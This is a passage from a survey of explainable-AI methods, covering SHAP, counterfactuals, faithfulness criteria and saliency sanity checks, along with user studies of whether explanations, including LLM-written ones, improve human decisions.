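Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. SHAP starts from the reference and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Each input's share, its Shapley value, is the average change in the score it causes over all possible orders of switching.

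Let F be the set of inputs, and let v(S) be the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. With two inputs, the first bracket is always ½.

Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with an approved one who has both advantages. The score starts at 0.8. Switching only income to the refused applicant's value gives 0.3, switching only credit history gives 0.5, and switching both gives 0.2. So

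φ for income = ½(0.3 − 0.8) + ½(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.4,

φ for history = ½(0.5 − 0.8) + ½(0.2 − 0.3) = −0.2.

The two amounts add up to −0.6, the gap between the applicants. This method splits the formula's 0.2 bonus for having both advantages equally between the inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing the output meets three conditions: the amounts add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's amount doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every situation.

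However, the division is unique only after someone has chosen the reference, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean history | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Low income, clean history | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| High income, no clean history | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Average of all four kinds, if equally common | 0.45 | −0.175 | −0.075 |

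Income gets 0 in the second row because both applicants have a low income. An applicant told only that "income contributed nothing" would wrongly conclude that a higher income makes no difference. SHAP usually compares people with an average over a dataset, as in the last row, so the same refusal could get a different explanation at a bank with richer customers.

The amounts are also not predictions, though they are easy to mistake for them. Income gets −0.4 when the comparison is with the approved applicant. A high income would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and the bank would still refuse the loan, but a reader could easily take the −0.4 to mean that the score would rise to 0.6, which is enough for approval.

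Correlated inputs cause another problem. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP so that the known inputs help to predict the missing ones. Suppose the bank's files include a postcode that the formula doesn't use, and everyone in one district has a high income while everyone in the other has a low one, so the postcode reveals the income. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, income and postcode would each get about −0.09 and credit history about −0.07. If the calculation instead treats the inputs as independent, a common shortcut that Lundberg and Lee also describe, postcode gets 0. An auditor who used the first version might wrongly accuse the bank of scoring people by address.

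### What would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Ideally, according to the paper, the explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision while everything else stays the same.

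For the toy bank's applicant, a high income alone gives 0.5 and a clean history alone gives 0.3, so neither is enough. Together they give 0.8. The counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had both a high income and a clean history. This tells the applicant what would have changed the decision, which neither LIME nor SHAP made clear. Anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual with a single query.

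This explanation doesn't show how much each input matters. The applicant can't tell that income affects the score more than credit history does, or that a high income alone would leave them only 0.1 short of the threshold. They also can't tell that a high income would be enough if the bank lowered the threshold to 0.5. The explanation holds only as long as the bank keeps the same model and threshold.

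A real lending model has many inputs, so there may be many such explanations. The same applicant might get the loan with €3,000 less debt, or with a slightly higher salary and two more years in the same job. Wachter and colleagues therefore think several explanations are often more useful than the single closest one, and that which ones to give should depend partly on what the person can change. They also allow for inputs that change together. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero, so an explanation that changes only the salary may be impossible to follow in practice.

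Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for operators, auditors and the people a decision affects. They recommend surrogates, which they say include LIME and SHAP, for developers and auditors. The toy example supports giving counterfactuals to applicants who want to know what to do next. But an applicant who suspects the bank used a forbidden factor needs more, because a counterfactual about debt could be true even if the model also penalised people for their birthplace.

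### Faithful to which behaviour?

For the refused applicant, attribution A assigns 0.4 to a high income and 0.2 to a clean history, as the equal-weight surrogate does. Attribution B assigns them 0.3 and 0.1, the effect of changing each one alone. When only one input changes, B predicts the new score exactly and A is 0.1 too high, whichever input it is. When both change, the score rises by 0.6, as A predicts, but B predicts a rise of only 0.4. Neither attribution is more faithful in general, even though the whole model is known.

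Real tests conflict in the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers three of them:

- Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the output when someone alters the input.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score drops when someone removes the inputs that the explanation calls important.
- Sufficiency measures how far the score drops when someone keeps only those inputs.

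The paper finds that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another test, which checks whether the amounts attributed to the features add up to the change in the model's output. SHAP passes this test automatically because its amounts add up by design.

The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the choice explicit. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input, and it must predict their effects to within a stated tolerance. By this definition, B is faithful for single changes and A for the double change. The paper also requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in this way, or otherwise prepared for them. Without such preparation, a test can mislead. For example, an ordinary training set contains nothing like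 a photograph with half its patches greyed out, so the model's response to one may reveal little about how it handles whole photographs.

A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of gradients of step functions. If a bank approves everyone with at least €1,000 in their account and refuses everyone else, an applicant with €600 would still be refused with €590 or €610, so the gradient of the decision at €600 is zero. That is accurate, but it doesn't show the applicant that their balance decided the outcome.

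Researchers rarely know the model's formula, so they usually have no correct explanation to compare with. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers rely heavily on computed scores instead. Because these scores conflict, a claim that a method is "faithful" means little unless it specifies the test used.

### Heatmaps that ignored the model

Some methods fail a much easier test, which is whether their heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing. In one experiment, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A heatmap that stays the same after all the weights have been randomized can't help anyone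 find faults in what the network learned.

In another experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. If the heatmaps from such a network look like those from a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

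The result was mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took the sign of each pixel's value into account, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, so a person judging by eye could easily have mistaken a meaningless heatmap for a good one.

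*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends partly on the images used. When the images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed, highlighting the relevant object for trained networks and producing visibly different maps for random ones. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful in other settings. Passing is also limited evidence that a method's heatmaps are accurate, since a heatmap can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

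### Methods that contradict each other

People who use these methods at work often have to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

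The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. If one explanation ranks income, debt and age as the top three inputs, and another ranks debt, income and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which makes 15 pairs, on four kinds of data:

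| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,937 US defendants, 7 inputs | With a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| 1,000 German loan applicants, 20 inputs | Disagreement was generally stronger than for the defendants |
| News articles | For most pairs, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 |
| Photographs | LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely over large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient methods hardly agreed at all over pixels (0.001) |

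They then showed pairs of explanations to researchers and practitioners, who judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they settled such conflicts, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

Some of this disagreement may not be error. In the toy model, income gets 0.4, 0.34 or 0.3 depending on which changes a method includes, and each figure is correct for its purpose. The finding about practitioners is more worrying, because someone who picks a favourite method probably hasn't asked which purpose it suits.

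*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model by adding agreement between explanation methods to its training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare practitioners some choices between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that poor approximations are not the only problem. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the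 amount it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a bank scores people by income alone. An applicant scores 0.5, and the average score is 0.6. Completeness requires income's amount to be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This amount depends only on the applicant's score and the average, so it is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's income. The applicant therefore can't tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

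The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model of each kind with the same attribution, so no one can tell the two apart from the attribution alone. If a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to label at least 80% of rising models correctly, then in the worst case it will also label at least 80% of falling models "rising", which is no better than guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time.

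The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously and models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, so it doesn't apply to linear models, where these methods give the right answer, or directly to the toy bank's yes-or-no inputs. It also covers only the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and another local method sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

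They recommend querying the model directly instead, by changing the input many times and recording the output. This works well for a few inputs. Suppose small changes to the input can only cause equally small changes in the output, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs varied together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 queries. A bank can run that many queries for one disputed refusal, but it first has to decide exactly what it wants to know.

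*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap between size and direction in language models. It compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 features inside a model. For a simple linear classifier built on those features, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, but the correlation for direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. In this setting, SHAP could help someone choose which features to examine first, but not predict which way changing them would push the output.

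*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, for inputs that carry overlapping information. Suppose income and postcode are so closely correlated that one model can rely on income and another on postcode with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, but a stable ranking must stay the same if the bank retrains and gets the other model. No ranking that puts every input in order can therefore be both faithful and stable. The bank could instead report a tie, which is less satisfying but reflects the data more accurately. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

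### Replacing the black box

If several very different models predict equally well, one of them may be simple enough to understand. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should look for that model instead of explaining an opaque one, at least when a decision deeply affects someone's life.

Rudin first argues that if a separate explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong for some people, and they usually can't tell that theirs is wrong.

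A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores calculated without it. ProPublica's inference is the same mistake as accusing the toy bank of using postcodes. An experiment that changed only the person's race in the input would settle the question, but the company keeps the model secret.

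Heatmaps also don't show how the model uses the parts of an image they highlight. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the map for the correct label would think it explained the classification.

Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, which is hard if they don't know what the score already covers.

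#### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Lundberg and Lee present SHAP as a response to a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin calls the belief that one must be traded for the other a myth, and cites DARPA's chart as an example of that belief. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018.

The main counterexample is a set of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS chooses the list of rules that minimises

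share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the algorithm found the best possible list in under a minute. The list's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

This shows that COMPAS gained no accuracy from being secret or from using 130 entries. It is weaker evidence about machine learning because, as Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by reading its models, noticing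 errors in the data and correcting them. In the end, its most accurate models were simple.

In Craven and Shavlik's results from the 1990s, TREPAN's small trees came closer to the networks' accuracy than ordinary decision trees did. Much of the apparent loss in accuracy from using a readable model therefore came from a poor method of finding trees. But the best trees needed a network to learn from.

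Rudin's claim is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan application data. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers think deep networks have a large advantage in recognising images, playing games and translating. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks such models can be made interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy. So the two sides disagree mostly about images and text, and much less about credit scoring.

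Readable models have other drawbacks. Finding the best one can be computationally hard, and it takes people who know the subject. Companies that sell individual predictions could lose their business if customers could read the model. Rudin largely rejects the related worry that loan applicants would game a published model, arguing that if applicants can improve their scores without becoming better borrowers, the bank has designed the score badly.

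Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require the organisation using the black box to show that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever qualify. This would be hard for an organisation such as a bank to prove. Rudin's milder proposal, requiring organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would be easier to enforce and would produce the evidence that this dispute lacks.

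### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher defends post hoc explanation against the charge that it only rationalises. Critics say a surrogate model can't provide much understanding because it calculates its results differently from the original model and doesn't always match it. Fleisher agrees that surrogates have these two defects, but argues that scientific models have them too and still provide understanding.

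Idealised models can help people understand the world even though their assumptions are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, and a common model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher finds three benefits of such idealisations in LIME. Its linear formula is simple enough to grasp. Setting an input's weight to zero signals that the input makes no important difference. Concentrating on small changes separates the patterns people care about from the countless others inside a network. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though the network's calculations were nothing like a linear formula.

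This answers the claim that a simplified explanation can never give understanding, which Páez had also argued against. Fleisher acknowledges that it doesn't show that any particular explanation succeeds, and cites Krishna and colleagues' findings as a reason to worry that many current explanations are poorly supported. For instance, people who use LIME often don't know where its surrogate stops approximating the model accurately.

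In the toy model, the surrogate 0.15 + 0.4I + 0.2H is a good idealisation, since it gets every decision right and is never off by more than 0.05. The Shapley amounts for the approved reference give a very similar formula, 0.2 + 0.4I + 0.2H, which is exact for the refused applicant. But it gives 0.6 to someone with only a high income, whom the bank refuses with a score of 0.5. Nobody could tell which formula to trust for that person without checking them against the bank's model.

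Fleisher also holds that a bank owes a refused applicant the actual reasons for the decision. If the model is as simple as the toy bank's, the bank can state the rule itself in the refusal letter. A bank that uses a deep network would have to test each reason against the model before putting it in the letter.

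## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A bank can check every reason in a refusal letter against its model and still send a letter that the applicant can't use. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps anyone. Researchers have run many such experiments, and the benefits in most of them were smaller than people in the field had hoped.

### What people want from an explanation

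*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the person asks why the label wasn't "octopus", that answer doesn't help, and the program should explain that it has no such category.

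People also expect an explanation to give only one or two of a great many causes, and they choose those causes in a biased way. They fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows, often in conversation. They find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause, so "applicants like you often default" would be a poor explanation for refusing a loan even if it were true.

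A counterfactual explanation suits this pattern because it treats approval as the foil. SHAP also needs a foil, its reference score, but whoever runs the method chooses that score, and the applicant may have had a different comparison in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that a contrastive explanation is easier to produce than an account of the whole model.

Miller claims that all why-questions are contrastive, but Räz disagrees. An applicant may ask which income figure the bank used. The answer explains part of the result without comparing it to anything, and if the figure is wrong, the applicant may need nothing else. Someone who asks how the model decides in general isn't making a comparison either.

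Fitting an explanation to a listener usually means simplifying it. Räz points out that warning a layperson about every inaccuracy in a simplified account would bring back the overload that simplifying was meant to prevent. Räz suggests having an expert guide the listener through the differences between the simplified and full accounts, but this is expensive.

### What a user study can measure

According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can change how they present a model and then measure what people do. Their participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Suppose that one participant first estimates $0.8 million for an apartment and guesses that the model will say $1.0 million. The model says $1.2 million, the participant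 settles on $1.1 million, and the apartment sells for $0.9 million. A study could record four things:

- Satisfaction: how helpful, clear or trustworthy the participant says the explanation was.
- Mental model: how well the participant can predict the system. The guess was off by |1.2 − 1.0| = $0.2 million.
- Task performance: how good the final answer is. It was off by |0.9 − 1.1| = $0.2 million.
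- Reliance: how closely the participant follows the system. One measure is "weight of advice", the distance the participant moved divided by the distance to the model's prediction. Here it is |1.1 − 0.8| / |1.2 − 0.8| = 0.75.

This participant's first estimate was only $0.1 million off, and relying heavily on the model made the final estimate worse. A study that measured success by reliance would have counted this as a good result.

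Average performance can also mislead. Suppose a bank's model is right about 80% of applicants. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 85% of its correct outputs and rejects 50% of its wrong ones, so 78% of decisions are right (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%). With explanations, the officer accepts 95% of the correct outputs but rejects only 10% of the wrong ones, and 78% of decisions are still right (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%). If a recession cuts the model's accuracy to 60% and the officer accepts and rejects outputs at the same rates, 71% of decisions will be right without explanations and 61% with them. For this reason, researchers now often report reliance separately for correct and wrong outputs.

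### What DARPA's teams found

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, reports 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on the online platform Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen performance. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Measures could also change over time, so results from a single short session may be misleading. These lessons are reported without effect sizes, and the one about wrong outputs conflicts with several of the experiments below.

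In one of the programme's studies, understanding a system did not mean doing the job equally well. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained a classifier of chest images by showing similar examples. Radiologists who used it were better at predicting the classifier's answer than at telling whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

### No best explanation at Oregon State

The Oregon State team in DARPA's programme wanted to help people judge when to let an AI agent act for them. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team's approach changed as the experiments went on.

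In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent play a simple game in which it steered a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw heatmaps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing what kinds of reward it expected from each option, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent worked.

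Only the group that saw both reward bars and heatmaps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The reward bars helped more than the heatmaps with predicting the next move, but results in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. The best explanation depended on the measure and the situation.

The team suspected that the agent itself was part of the problem because it had no explicit model of the game to explain. They built a new agent that planned by searching a tree of possible moves, and showed people the tree. In a comparison with 22 students, the 11 who saw the planning agent made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw an agent without such a plan.

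The largest gain came from giving people a procedure for using explanations. Since the 1970s, the US Army has used "after-action reviews" to go over what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted this for AI. People first wrote down what they thought the agent should do, then watched it act, looked at the explanation and answered set questions. Two groups of experienced players received the same explanations, but only one used the review procedure. The group with the procedure reported 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and more of its reports described real flaws.

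Both groups had the explanations, so this experiment shows the value of the procedure, not of the explanations. Dodge and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI system is a form of education, and that researchers should stop treating an explanation as a finished product. Few loan applicants will take the time for such training, but a bank could give it to its loan officers.

### A clear model and an odd apartment

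Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two inputs or eight, with or without its formula. A fifth group had no model. The four groups saw the same predictions, except for one of the unusual apartments, so any difference between them had to come from how the model was presented.

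People who could read the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's output. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could read the formula, and so could have seen the cause of the error, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and typical American prices gave the same result.

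The likely reason is that the formula took up their attention. When people in the third experiment had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage.

These results matter for Rudin's argument that people should use readable models instead of black boxes. The formula was completely faithful because it was the model itself, yet it didn't help laypeople notice an obvious error. An auditor with a week to examine it might well find the error.

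### Explanations that persuade

Before 2020, many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI alone usually did better than the person and the AI together in the studies they reviewed. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI's help. The AI reached 87% by itself, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy.

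They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with roughly 100 in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

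On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence scores alone and 88% when the AI's answer was also explained. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as with the imaginary loan officer above. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves.

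Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve, as can happen when people doubt an answer but can't work out the right one.

### Combining the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

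People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. They found that adding explanations made no significant difference, and they advise researchers to put less effort into explanations. This advice goes a little far, because the pooled studies used very different explanations, and averaging them could hide the benefit of a useful kind.

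*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants were told if their answers were right. They got this feedback in only 10 papers. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though the uncertainty range included zero and the estimate rests on 24 results.

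This makes sense, since people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if nobody tells them about the mistakes. But no study in the collection varied feedback within an experiment, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct. Their human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations. A loan officer gets poor feedback because it takes years to learn whether a borrower repays.

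### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. The evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed so far, and the benefit seems to depend on whether people can check the explanation themselves.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. People solved 37.0% of them alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When the answer came with an explanation, either a heatmap or text from a language model, accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but people were more confident. In a second experiment with 100 people, no form of explanation beat the AI's answer alone.

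The result was the opposite on LSAT questions. Eighty people, in groups of 20, saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The questions were selected so that 60% of these answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, and people who also read the model's explanations scored 72.5%. Those who read the explanations accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). People who read explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, scored only 55.5%.

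A written argument about an LSAT question is easier to check than a sentence about a visual pattern, because a reader can compare each step with the question's text. This would explain the difference, but the experiments didn't test it, and the groups were small, with 20 people each. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the model's errors.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could hardly check. They showed high school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

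| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

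Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while traces raised acceptance of right answers and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. With 25 people per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

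People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the reasoning trace in only 56.5%, although another model had written the argument after the answer was given. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they rated the trace as helpful and 66.7% when they rated it as unhelpful, perhaps because a confusing trace often came with a wrong answer. Choosing explanations by user ratings would have meant choosing the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

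An experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives some support to two-sided arguments. People who read a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. There was no evidence that they did better than the model alone.

In most of these experiments, researchers ask questions with one right answer and make sure the AI is often wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so researchers can't always tell when someone relied on it too much. People may also behave differently with a model that is nearly always right, since they get little practice at spotting its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance,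 finds mixed results overall and notes that studies have often reported that explanations cause people to rely on AI too much.

### How many papers test their claims on people?

All these experiments are a small part of the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how small. The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, leaving 18,254 papers from about a decade.

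A second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people assessed each of the 253 papers that remained. A paper passed if it reported any experiment in which people tested the proposed method. Comparing a method's output with labels people had supplied earlier didn't count, nor did claiming that a model was explainable by design. The team set aside 16 papers as off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 passed. That is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

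The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues never opened the other 18,001 papers, so they missed any test with people that an abstract didn't mention in the right words. They say that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that only one in five included an evaluation with users. That survey is a better guide to the field's more prominent work.

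The tests also varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured satisfaction at best, because they asked little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had people compare it with an obviously bad one.

Since studies with people are slow and costly, some researchers hope to use AI models as substitutes. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries this on several earlier experiments. One of them, by Chen and colleagues, had found that people's accuracy improved only when the explanation showed them similar cases. On one of its two tasks, the AI models were so accurate without explanations that they had little room to improve, so their results on that task can't show whether explanations would help people.

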